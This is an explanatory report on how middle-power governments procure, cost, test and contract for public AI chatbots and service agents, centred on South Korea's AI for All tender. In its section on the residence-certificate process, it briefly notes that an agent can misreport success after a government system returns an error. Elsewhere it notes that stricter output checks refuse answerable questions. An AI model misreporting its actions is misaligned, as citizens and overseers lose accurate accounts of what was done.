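# Public chatbots and government-service agents in middle powers: buying them, testing them and answering for their errors

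## What public chatbots and service agents are, and why middle powers want them

A public chatbot is a conversational AI service that a government provides or funds for the general public. A service agent is an AI assistant that takes steps in government systems for a citizen, such as checking eligibility for a benefit or applying for it. South Korea plans to offer both for free through its AI for All (모두의 AI) programme, which opens on 15 December 2026. Other governments have begun with one or the other.

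A middle power here means a state with real economic and administrative capacity that does not lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Examples include South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The term is disputed because there is no agreed test for which states qualify. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes any country that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aims to influence the technology, which excludes very few countries. Global Solutions Initiative's *Building digital infrastructure for the AI era* (2026) draws on interviews with officials of "Middle Power states" as different as Germany, Japan, Cambodia and Senegal, while Liu (2026), at Cambridge's Bennett School, writes of "so-called middle powers".

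### Three kinds of service

Each of these services is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can support many services. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, and it then writes replies piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. This method makes the model fluent on almost any subject but does not ensure that its answers reflect the current version of a benefit rule.

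The simplest kind of service answers general questions. It explains a maths problem, drafts a letter or translates a message, as ChatGPT does and as the chatbot half of AI for All will do. Another kind, such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat, explains government services, including who qualifies, which form to use and when the deadline is. The most ambitious kind, such as Ukraine's Diia.AI, carries out tasks in government systems. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) lists these tasks for the Korean agent: issuing resident registration transcripts, booking public facilities, recommending scholarships and applying for welfare benefits.

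One product can do all of this in a single conversation, and the citizen may not notice when it switches from one kind of help to another. The people running it need to notice, because the consequences of a mistake change. A wrong answer about history leaves someone misinformed, while one about a benefit can cost a family money that the state owed them, and a wrong action can alter an official record or send a personal document to a stranger.

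In the United States, by comparison, the White House opened the portal America.gov in September 2026. At launch, it drew its answers from more than 29,000 official sources but only gave information, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and that the president has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

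### How a chatbot answers a question about a benefit

A father who has just cut his working hours might ask a government chatbot whether he can get help with childcare costs. His question can itself lead to a wrong answer if he leaves out a fact that decides his case, such as his child's age or his partner's income, and the chatbot doesn't ask for it.

The next step is retrieval, in which the software fetches official text and gives it to the model to base its answer on. In a common design, engineers split the government's web pages into short passages beforehand and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the father's question in the same way and picks the few passages closest to it. Passages close in meaning to the question may still be the wrong ones, such as last year's rates, the rules of a scheme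 with a similar name, or the general rule without the exception for part-time workers that appears three paragraphs later.

The model then drafts a reply from the question, the passages and a set of standing instructions. The typical failure at this step is hallucination, where the model states as fact something that has no basis in its sources or in reality, such as an income limit that appears in none of the passages. Retrieval reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model can still fill gaps in the passages with plausible guesses.

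Before the father sees the draft, more software checks it. This software may compare each claim with the passages, remove personal data, or block subjects outside the service's remit. A stricter check lets fewer errors through but refuses more questions that the chatbot could have answered well, so the operator has to decide how much of each to accept. If the draft passes, the father receives the answer with a link to its source. The process can still fail at this point if he does not open the link.

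Designers of such a system aim for grounded answers, in which the retrieved official text supports every claim. Even a fully grounded answer can be false if the official page is out of date or the search retrieved text about the wrong scheme. A check that compares the draft only with the retrieved text cannot catch these errors.

### How an agent obtains a residence certificate

An AI agent usually means a system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. Handling a request for a residence certificate, which proves where a person lives, is a good example because it is so routine.

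1. The agent sends the citizen to an identity check, usually the state's existing digital login. The check may admit the wrong person, such as a relative who has borrowed the phone, or shut out the right one, such as a resident who has no smartphone.
2. The citizen grants a delegation, the permission to see certain data or take certain steps on their behalf. This goes wrong when the permission is wider than the task, or when people agree to a screen they have not read.
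3. The agent calls the agency's system. It sends a structured request that names the person and the document, through a connection that the agency has opened for the purpose. It may fill in a field wrongly and order the version that lists the whole household, when the landlord needed one name. If no reply arrives and it tries again, it may order the document twice. The system may also be down.
4. The agency's system sends back a confirmation, which the agent passes on with the certificate. A model can misreport this step and announce success after the system has returned an error, and the citizen may find out only at the landlord's office.
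5. The service keeps a record of who asked, what they permitted, what request went out and what came back. If the record is missing or incomplete, nobody can establish later whether the citizen, the agent or the agency made the mistake. That weakens the citizen's claim to redress, the means by which a person harmed by an error gets it corrected or compensated.

If the third step fails because a register is offline, an agent can only tell the user so plainly. South Korea had a severe failure of this kind, before any agent was involved, in September 2025, when a battery caught fire while workers were moving equipment at the government's data centre in Daejeon. All 709 government systems there stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

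The same committee, 국가인공지능전략위원회, expected problems at the other steps. Its national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists malfunction, misuse of permissions, circumvention of policy and leaks of personal data among the risks of agents. The plan gives the science ministry and the privacy regulator until the fourth quarter of 2026 to work out countermeasures. AI for All opens to the public in the same quarter.

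Small failure rates also compound over a chain of steps. Suppose each of the five steps works 99 times in 100 and the failures are independent of one another. The whole task then succeeds about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), and a service handling a million requests a month would fail some 49,000 of them. These numbers are invented, but failures compound in real services too. This is one reason governments need assurance, meaning the tests, documents and outside checks that give grounds for trusting a system in a stated use. The stated use matters because evidence that a model explains the certificate correctly does not show that it can safely order one.

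### The reasons governments give

South Korea's first reason for wanting a public chatbot is its dependence on foreign platforms. Roughly half of its 51 million people used generative AI in February 2026, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to market research cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), on the government's own news site, describes the worry that foreign companies tightly limit their free versions and can raise prices or end a service as they choose. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, argued on security grounds that a country that leaves the whole basis of its AI to others is helpless when supply stops, prices rise or the other side changes policy, as 최 reported in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장* (2026). President Lee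 Jae-myung has added the protection of national data as a reason, pointing to a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he told ministers on 1 December, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

Canada's government reasons in a similar way. In ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the federal industry department promises the country more control over its future and computing infrastructure under Canadian governance. (The Canadian strategy also bears the name AI for All, but it has no connection with the Korean programme.)

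Chatham House concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence, though they can gain some control and leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns about dependence but also advises against self-sufficiency. AI for All still relies on foreign hardware, as the government is supplying its operators with processors from the American firm Nvidia (장, 2026, *해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*). A domestic chatbot protects citizens if a foreign company raises its prices or changes its terms, but does much less to protect them if the supply of chips is interrupted.

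The second reason is access. 장 reports government figures of about 23 million generative AI users and about a third of the population using no AI at all. These figures presumably measure use in different ways, because 23 million users in a country of 51 million would leave more than half the population as non-users. Kim and Han add that only some 2 million of the users pay. For the other 21 million, a free service without usage limits would be a clear improvement if its quality held up. It is less obvious how a free service would help people who use no AI, since they could already use a limited chatbot for free. SK Telecom, which leads one of the three company teams behind AI for All, has a more promising idea for them. It would offer access by phone call and text message to people who struggle with apps and websites, as 안 reported in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토* (2026).

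Governments also expect cheaper services, although they tend to write more about speed and convenience than money. ISED refers to "faster, better services". The Korean action plan calls for a single AI-based platform for dealings with the state, and for a welfare model that no longer depends on people knowing what to apply for. The OECD's review of Korea's digital government, *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, lists more efficient internal operations among the possible gains. A chatbot could plausibly save money when it settles a question that would otherwise have gone to a call centre. Those savings shrink with every wrong answer that sends someone back to the call centre with a bigger problem. A welfare system that finds more of the people entitled to help will also spend more, though that may be the right result.

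The last reason is to create demand for domestic firms. Canada intends to use the government as a key customer for its leading AI companies. South Korea goes further by creating the customers. 장 describes a design in which public demand gives domestic models large-scale use, since their makers have had far less of it than the American companies. Kim Yong-beom called this a state that organises a market, carrying the early risk and withdrawing once the market can support itself. People in the Korean industry told 장 that usage won with government support still has to turn into profit and sales abroad, and a free national service may draw customers away from the private subscriptions it is supposed to encourage. Supporting domestic firms is also in some tension with the aim of access, because a citizen who wants help with a tax form has no particular interest in which country's model supplies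 it.

### The free chatbots that people already have

The main objection to a government paying for a chatbot is that good free ones already exist. The programme's own sponsors take this seriously. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the project's kickoff meeting in September that it would fail unless it differed clearly from foreign AI, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026). A vice-president of Kakao, another of the companies leading a team, conceded at the same event that American tools would be hard to beat on performance alone for now, as 안 reported. In December, President Lee doubted that people would stay with a public service with no evident advantage over private products, and asked for incentives, according to 吳 (2026), in *南韓推全民免費公共AI 串聯行政服務搶攻數位轉型*.

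Bae says the service will be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid products, but AsiaOne reports no test to support that figure. If it is accurate, the service could still be better than the free versions that most Korean AI users have. People who already pay, or whose needs the free versions meet, would have little reason to switch.

The stronger reply is that foreign products cannot reach national administrative systems. 吳 reports that a researcher at Korea University's AI institute told the press that a direct connection to government resources is one of the natural advantages of a public service. An ordinary commercial chatbot does lack this access, and it has no authority to issue a certificate from a state register. But an agency decides who may connect to its systems, and it could admit a service that runs on a foreign model if the law and its security rules allowed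 it. The reply is therefore a good argument for a service agent under public control, but a much weaker one for a free general-purpose chatbot, and it does not settle whether the underlying model must be domestic.

It also depends on whether the agent is ready. Bae has said the services will include agent functions connected with government systems (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). 吳, however, describes a platform that starts with basic chatbot functions and expands in 2027 to agents that book train tickets and handle administrative procedures. On that timetable, people who try AI for All in its first weeks will mostly use the chatbot functions, which compete directly with ChatGPT.

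## Choosing how to obtain the service

South Korea is paying three groups of companies to run AI for All. Another government could copy that approach, build its own chatbot on a rented model, work with an AI company that charges nothing, buy commercial subscriptions for its people, or commission a single state assistant. Its choice affects who can change the model, who can read citizens' questions, who pays when use grows, and how hard it will be to leave the arrangement.

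| Route and example | Who controls the model | Who holds the data | Who pays | How the state can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised competing services (South Korea) | The companies, within the programme's conditions | The companies, under the programme's terms | The state supplies chips and plans an operating subsidy | Stop funding one operator and keep the others |
| In-house build on a rented model (GOV.UK Chat) | The developer makes it and the department picks the version | The department, in its own cloud account | The department, usually by use | Switch to another model; leaving the cloud provider is harder |
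| Unpaid partnership (the GOV.UK assistant) | The AI company | Depends on the agreement | The company, at least during the pilot | Take over the system or let the pilot end |
| Subscriptions for the population (Malta) | The AI company | The AI company | The state, for a fixed period | Let the subscriptions lapse |
| One state assistant (the UAE's mira) | Not announced | Government bodies hold the records it will use | The state | Not announced |

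### Subsidising competing services

The Korean science ministry chose teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. It is supplying them with a combined 512 Nvidia B200 processors this year and plans to subsidise nationwide operating costs from 2027, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*. The companies run the services and choose the models, but must meet a quota for domestic ones.

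With this route, suppliers keep competing after the ministry has chosen them. If one service gives bad answers, people can switch to another, and the ministry can cut one operator's funding without closing the programme. It can also put the same questions to all three services and publish the results. But the ministry must test three services and secure three sets of connections to government systems. Its influence over the companies also depends on the subsidy, because a free service without usage limits costs more to run with each new user. An operator that finds the payments too small can lower the quality of its answers long before it withdraws.

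### Building in-house on a rented model

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has documented this route in unusual detail. According to its October 2025 record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the department's engineers wrote the software that handles each question. The software calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model inside the government's own Amazon cloud account. Only people with access to that account can see what users type, and the government's AI team keeps questions and answers for 12 months. Anthropic provided advice and engineering support, but the department gave no outside company access to data for developing the chatbot.

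The department also took on a lot of work. Its team filtered more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages down to about 100,000, mainly to keep out personal data, and split those into roughly 700,000 passages for retrieval. It wrote test questions with ideal answers, ran automated and manual evaluations, and worked with the government's AI Security Institute on attempts to break the safeguards. A government without such a team would have to hire a contractor, who would hold much of the knowledge that makes this route attractive. The trial in the record had at most 2,000 users over four weeks, so it is weak evidence about running a national service.

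### Working with an AI company without payment

The same department sought unpaid partners for its next project, an assistant that helps people through major life events such as returning to work. The tender notice, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), lists an estimated value of £0. The department ran an open competition with a deadline 25 days after the notice was published. The contract was to run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. The department selected Anthropic, which had signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025.

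A company may accept such terms for the experience, the publicity and a good position if a paid contract follows. The state gets scarce engineers for free and can stop after the pilot having spent little on fees. But unpaid work suits large companies best, though the notice describes the contract as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities. Few of these could afford to develop an assistant for a year or more without income.

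A department can leave a supplier by letting the contract end, but it could then find that only the supplier's engineers understand the system. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that Anthropic's staff are working alongside officials so that the UK government can eventually run the system alone. That is a sensible aim, though the government would still be renting the model even if it ran the surrounding software itself.

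### Buying subscriptions for the population

When South Korea opened bidding in July 2026, the press called it the first G20 country to offer free AI to all its citizens (for example, Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026). Malta, which is not in the G20, had already launched a national scheme on 16 May. Anyone there aged 14 or over can log in with the national e-ID, take a free online course of about two hours and then receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot (Government of Malta, *Malta first in the world*, 2026). The offer will extend to Maltese citizens abroad (OpenAI, 2026). The course, AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for Everyone"), comes from the University of Malta and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which also distributes the subscriptions.

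Estonia started earlier with a narrower group. Its AI Leap programme set out to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, to 20,000 secondary-school pupils from September 2025, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*. After South Korea's announcement, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim offered subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 in late July, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). The subscriptions last three months, and recipients must take a course first, according to TMTPost's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* (2026). *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported in October that the government had announced another 100,000 subscriptions after a strong response.

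More than 29,000 people in Malta had registered and started the course within seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Malta has about 540,000 people, so after almost six months around 6 per cent of them had become eligible for a subscription through a scheme open to nearly everyone. Those who enrolled were probably keener on AI than those who did not. The course may teach people to use the tools better, but it also requires two hours from the people least likely to try them.

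Malta has not disclosed what it pays OpenAI. Schembri refused to lay the agreement before parliament, citing commercially sensitive information, and offered instead to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked. The Next Web (2026) put the retail value at about $130 million if every resident enrolled, based on ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. The 32,000 people who finished the course would account for less than $8 million of that if they all chose ChatGPT Plus. Malta did disclose the price of Microsoft's Copilot for its own officials. According to the government's IT agency, MITA, it cost €4 million for more than 8,000 people over two years, or at most €250 per official a year.

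Subscriptions are quick to arrange and need almost no government engineering, but they give the state the least control because the company runs the model and holds the conversations. Emerging Europe notes that Malta had not published the full terms on which the company processes, stores and trains on what people type. A subscription also provides only an ordinary commercial chatbot, which lacks the access to government systems that a service agent needs.

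### Commissioning one state assistant: the UAE's mira

The United Arab Emirates unveiled mira on 23 November 2026 as a personal assistant for all citizens and residents. It will be available from March 2027, starting with services for residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, according to Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. The government aims to offer all its services through mira by the end of 2027, about nine months after the first ones become available.

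Users will describe what they need in their own language, without having to know which office is responsible. mira will then draw on information that government bodies already hold, prepare the documents and process the service requirements. Officials also want it to act proactively. The target, according to The National's editorial *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026), is to predict people's needs and "meet them before they arise". An assistant that does this must look at personal records before the person asks for anything, so permission given at the time of the request would come too late.

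The supplier of mira is unclear, as neither Saseendran nor iFynx's *UAE Mira vs Saudi AI Assistant* (2026), a software company's comparison of the official statements, names one. According to iFynx, 17 partners joined FedAI, the government's new national platform for AI agents, on 27 November. Reports named Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the telecoms company Etisalat among them, but iFynx lists the full set of partners as unconfirmed, and joining the platform does not mean that a company built mira.

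The launch announcements, as both describe them, don't cover safeguards such as how users will confirm a step before mira takes it, who will correct its mistakes or who will test it. The government may have rules on these that it hasn't announced. Saudi Arabia has disclosed slightly more about its own assistant, which its data and AI authority is building for the first quarter of 2027. According to iFynx, an initial trial has 500 users and will expand to thousands.

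A single assistant suits a government that wants one entrance to every agency. One team can maintain the connections, and citizens have only one product to learn. But an error in a shared component can affect every service at once, and unhappy users have no rival assistant to switch to. The government therefore needs to keep its old websites and counters working. Leaving the supplier is also hardest with this option, unless the contract lets the state keep the connections to agencies and replace the model behind them.

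### What the bill depends on

Companies usually charge for a rented model by the token, a piece of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. The rate is higher for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. A government chatbot reads far more than the citizen types, because each question comes with standing instructions, retrieved passages and the earlier conversation. In a system like GOV.UK Chat, the model also uses tokens to sort the question and check the draft answer.

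Suppose a country has 1 million users who each ask 20 questions a month, or 240 million questions a year. For each question, the model reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, reading costs 1.8 cents and writing 0.75 cents, for a total of 2.55 cents per question, or about $6.1 million a year. Subscriptions for the same million people at ChatGPT Plus's published price of $20 a month would cost $240 million a year before any discount.

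| Scenario | Paying by use | Paying by subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users, 20 questions a month each | $6.1 million | $240 million |
| Each user asks twice as many questions | $12.2 million | $240 million |
| Twice as many users, same questions each | $12.2 million | $480 million |

The token counts and token prices are assumptions, and a real project should replace them with its own measurements and quotes. The comparison also favours the first column, which excludes the cost of engineers, cloud storage, testing and support, while a subscription buys many functions besides answering questions. Even so, on these assumptions a user would have to ask about 26 questions a day, every day, before the subscription became cheaper than the model charges.

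A subscription also protects the state from higher bills when people ask more questions, but the state pays in full for those who sign up and never return. When charged by use, the state pays only for what people use, so its bill rises as they ask more questions. Agents raise the bill further because one task can take many model calls, as do long conversations, because the model rereads what came before. With South Korea's supply of processors, the cost barely changes until the machines are full, and then users wait or somebody buys more machines.

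A temporary discount can hide this from the people setting the budget. With usage at half price, the first year in the example costs about $3.1 million. If use then doubles and the discount ends, the bill rises to $12.2 million, about four times the first year's cost.

### Free offers and fair competition

Such discounts are now common in the United States. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a multi-year agreement under which federal, state, local and tribal governments pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user a month. According to *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026), California signed its own version in December, a few months after a similar deal for Claude. Agencies there can buy through an existing state platform without a new procurement each time, and they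 don't have to commit to a minimum spend, according to *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026). These deals cover tools for officials, but a company could make the same offer for a public chatbot.

A free offer can avoid the competition a paid one would face. Procurement law commonly requires a tender only above a certain value, and the value of a free contract appears to be zero. DSIT's notice put the unpaid GOV.UK assistant below the threshold for that reason, though the department held an open competition anyway. A less careful buyer could accept the first free offer, build a service around it and later plausibly argue that only the existing supplier can continue.

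Public bodies in Britain have signed more than 280 AI deals worth over £500 million without any competitive process since Labour came to power, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). The campaign group's data came from a procurement intelligence firm and excludes long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. The law did not require a tender for 60 per cent of the contracts in the data, so the total is better evidence of permissive rules than of officials breaking them. The Cabinet Office did not explain the pattern to the group.

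The British government has answered parts of the criticism elsewhere. A Guardian article about Humphrey, a set of AI tools for officials, reported that the government has no overarching commercial agreements with the large AI companies and pays as it goes through existing cloud contracts, so that it can swap models as they improve. The article is preserved in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. The Stack reported that when MPs pointed to a review which found that the government does too little to use its scale as a buyer, the Cabinet Office and DSIT assured them that they were tackling this. The government has since announced money for smaller firms in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

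Being able to swap models gives a government good protection against overpaying later, but only if officials actually compare alternatives. It does little for a competitor that never had a chance to bid. As a simple safeguard, governments could value a free offer at its list price when deciding whether to hold a competition. At $15 per person a month, licences for 10,000 people are worth $1.8 million a year, far above the £207,720 at which, according to Good Law Project, British councils must hold a competition.

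### The terms that make later testing possible

Many of the checks a government will want after launch depend on rights it must secure before signing the contract. The most basic is the right to test the service. The GOV.UK Chat team could test its system with hostile questions because it ran the system itself. A government that buys a service from a supplier needs a contractual right to test the version citizens use, with the same instructions and filters, and to bring in outside testers. It also needs the right to publish the results, because otherwise the supplier can keep bad ones private.

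Test results go out of date when the model changes. DSIT's record gives the exact version of Claude it used, including its release date, which lets the team test a replacement before switching. With a consumer subscription, the company decides when to change the model. A useful contract clause would require several weeks' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its safety filters, and would keep the old version running while the government tests the new one. It should allow urgent security fixes sooner, with notice the same day.

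The contract should also list what the supplier may do with users' conversations and exclude every other use. A ban on "training" alone could still leave the company free to use them for product research or pass them to subcontractors. To investigate complaints, the state needs logs that it can search and export, including the model version, the passages retrieved and any action taken. Keeping logs longer makes investigation easier but leaves more personal information to steal, so the contract has to set a retention period, such as the 12 months that GOV.UK Chat uses.

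The contract should define what counts as an incident and set a deadline for reporting one. Without a definition, a supplier and a ministry can easily disagree about whether giving 40 people a wrong benefit figure qualifies. The clause should also cover serious faults that the supplier discovers through other customers, since the same model may be answering citizens' questions.

Liability caps deserve particular attention when the service is free. Contracts often cap a supplier's liability at a multiple of the fees paid, so the cap on a free service is zero. A government that accepts such a cap bears the whole cost of errors, including whatever it later owes to citizens. It can ask for a cap set at a fixed sum instead, although a company giving its product away may refuse. The government would then at least know that using the free service means paying for its errors.

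### Preparing to leave

Emerging Europe quotes Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher and co-founder of the AI company Pleias, comparing Malta's arrangement to the way cloud companies won their customers: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* reports that participants choose between OpenAI's product and Microsoft's, so the Emerging Europe article overstates the case when it says that Malta, unlike Estonia, did not hedge between suppliers. A more serious problem is that people may get used to the product before the first subscriptions run out in May 2027. Neither Schembri nor OpenAI's representative said at the launch what would happen then. People could pay for themselves, return to the free version or wait for the state to renew, and the company gains if they pay or the state renews.

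A government that builds its own chatbot still depends on outside suppliers. GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude as its main model, and Amazon supplies its search system, its database and the model that turns text into numbers. The team could replace Claude by rewriting the instructions and rerunning the tests. To replace the Amazon model, it would have to convert all 700,000 passages again, because different models produce numbers that are not comparable. Leaving Amazon altogether would be a much larger project. About 95 per cent of British public bodies spent money on the largest cloud platforms in 2023/24 (The Next Web, 2026).

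A government may also lose a supplier it wants to keep. A House of Commons committee warned in July 2026 that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, citing American restrictions on access to the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The law firm CMS advises departments to consider whether their agreements cover usage restrictions and the loss of a key provider. No clause can make a company supply a model that its own government forbids it to export, so departments also need a practical plan for losing access.

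Such a plan first requires that the state own its test questions, instructions, logs and connections to agencies, and that the supplier help with any handover at a price agreed in advance. The state should also keep a second model ready and run its full set of test questions on it, say twice a year. If the second model does much worse, officials learn how dependent they are on the first while they still have time to act.

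## How South Korea wrote its tender for a free national chatbot

South Korea's science ministry opened the call for AI for All on 13 July 2026 and asked for a finished national service by the end of the year. It planned to choose two or three private companies with experience of serving the general public, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, K-AI로 전 국민 무료 챗봇 만든다…연내 출시*. Eight days later, officials from the ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which was helping to assess the bids, explained the terms at a briefing in Seoul. Their answers, recorded by 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, settled only some of the terms.

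| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The ministry opens the call, with bids due on 11 August |
| 21 July | Officials brief possible bidders |
| 18 August | Bidding closes, a week later than planned |
| 28 August | The ministry selects SK Telecom, Kakao and KT |
| 16 October | Closed betas begin |
| 2 December | The ministry announces the joint launch and the names of the services |
| 15 December | All three services are due to open |

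### What each company had to build

Each bidder had to offer a general chatbot, a public-service agent and a speciality in any field where it had an advantage. The agent is meant to tell people in advance about public services they may need, check their eligibility and file their applications.

A company could connect AI for All to its existing products and choose between an app and a website. The ministry wanted a separate service, however, so a company could not simply add a few functions to a platform it already had. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official at the briefing, said that bidders without a model of their own could rent another Korean firm's or use one that its developer had released openly. This allowed companies whose main strength was their customer base to bid.

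The agent was the hardest product to promise, because no company can build it without the agencies whose systems it has to use. The winners had already described to the assessors what their agents would do when they started talks with ministries about opening up public data. Those talks began in the days after their selection, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*.

### What has to be free

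The required functions of the chatbot and the agent must in principle be free and have no usage limit. Companies may charge for their speciality services and advanced functions, or show advertising in them.

The companies will probably need income from the service. 김's July article reports that each company had to plan its own sources of revenue, including the use of what people type, so that it could maintain a certain standard without relying entirely on the state. More capable agents also cost more to run, so the ministry lets companies earn money as long as this does not harm the service's public purpose, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*.

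Basic functions are hard to separate from advanced ones. Suppose a mother asks the agent for help with childcare costs. Finding the right scheme and applying for it are part of the agent's stated job, so they should be free. But the company might treat a reminder to renew next year or a phone call to an office that hasn't replied as advanced. The distinction will also change over time, because functions that seem advanced in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. A clearer tender would list the free tasks and specify who updates the list each year.

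Advertising raises a different problem, because some consortium members sell things that citizens will ask about. Kakao's consortium includes Shinhan Bank, and KT's includes the property site Zigbang. Someone who asks whether they qualify for a state-backed housing loan could move from a free public function to a speciality service that carries a lender's advertisement in the same conversation, perhaps without noticing. The ministry could prevent this by banning advertising from any conversation that involves a public benefit.

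On 1 December, two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung said that he opposed making the service completely free and would prefer people to pay so that they recognise its value (최, 2026, *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*). One option likely to be discussed is giving users back at least the subscription price in local currency, which people can spend only in a particular area.

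A fee with a refund might cost users nothing overall, but they would have to pay first and get the money back in a less useful form. This gives the third of the population who use no AI, whom the programme is meant to reach, another reason not to start, though it is a small obstacle for people who already pay for ChatGPT.

### The quotas for domestic models

Domestic models must make up at least 50 per cent of a company's AI model use, and domestic models made by other firms must make up at least 30 per cent. The second quota prevents a winner from relying only on its own model. Companies may use foreign models only for functions that domestic ones handle badly, such as difficult reasoning or work with images and sound, and the state will not pay for that use.

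The standard for a domestic model comes from a separate state programme that supports Korean foundation models. It requires, among other things, that the developer trained the model from scratch rather than adapting one trained by somebody else, as many companies do. Lee Jong-geun said that a model eliminated from that programme could still count as domestic if the company judged that it met the standard. The ministry would have to inspect training records to confirm this.

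Press reports differ on the total domestic share required. *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) gives the minimum in the bidding guide as 80 per cent, the sum of the two quotas. But Lee Jong-geun said that a company with no model of its own could take half its use from other Korean firms and would then meet the 30 per cent quota as well. That suggests the smaller quota counts towards the larger one, in which case foreign models could supply up to half of the total rather than a fifth. The guide also gives more points for a higher domestic share and limits foreign models to the "necessary minimum", so bidders had good reason to promise much more than half. The exact minimum will matter more if a company finds after launch that its domestic models are too weak.

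It is also unclear what the percentages measure. At the briefing, Lee Jong-geun said only that the ministry was considering output tokens, meaning the text the models write. An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Of 1,000 requests, a company sends 900 easy ones to a domestic model, which writes 200 tokens for each. It sends the other 100 to a foreign model, which writes 2,700 tokens for each because it works through the problem before answering.

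| Measure | Domestic model | Foreign model | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Output tokens | 180,000 | 270,000 | 40% |

The company passes easily on one measure and fails on the other. Counting tokens also creates a loophole. If a foreign model solves a problem in 300 tokens and a domestic model rewrites the solution in 900, the domestic share is 75 per cent, although the foreign model did the difficult part. Unless the quota applies to each product separately, a company could also meet it by using a domestic model for the chatbot's many easy questions, while running its agent entirely on a foreign model. A government that copies these quotas should specify the unit, the period and the products covered, and keep the right to check the logs.

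The quotas may also hold down quality. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones, judging by benchmarks and public usability tests. The exception for difficult functions should help. But companies have to pay for foreign models themselves and cannot limit free use, so every hard question they send to one costs them money. The cheapest option is to let a weaker domestic model answer, and users often won't be able to tell.

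### Chips now, money later

The ministry had 512 Nvidia B200 chips to share out. Under its formula, two winners would get 256 each, while with three winners the highest-ranked would get 256 and the others 128 each. The ministry used the three-winner split, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*, wrongly gives 512 to each consortium, which would make the total three times the real one. The ministry has not published the ranking, so we can't tell from the formula which consortium received 256.

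Officials considered 512 chips enough because the companies are building services on existing models, which takes much less computing than training new ones. According to 박's August article, some consortia will also use their own processors. Whether this capacity is enough after launch depends mostly on how people use the agents.

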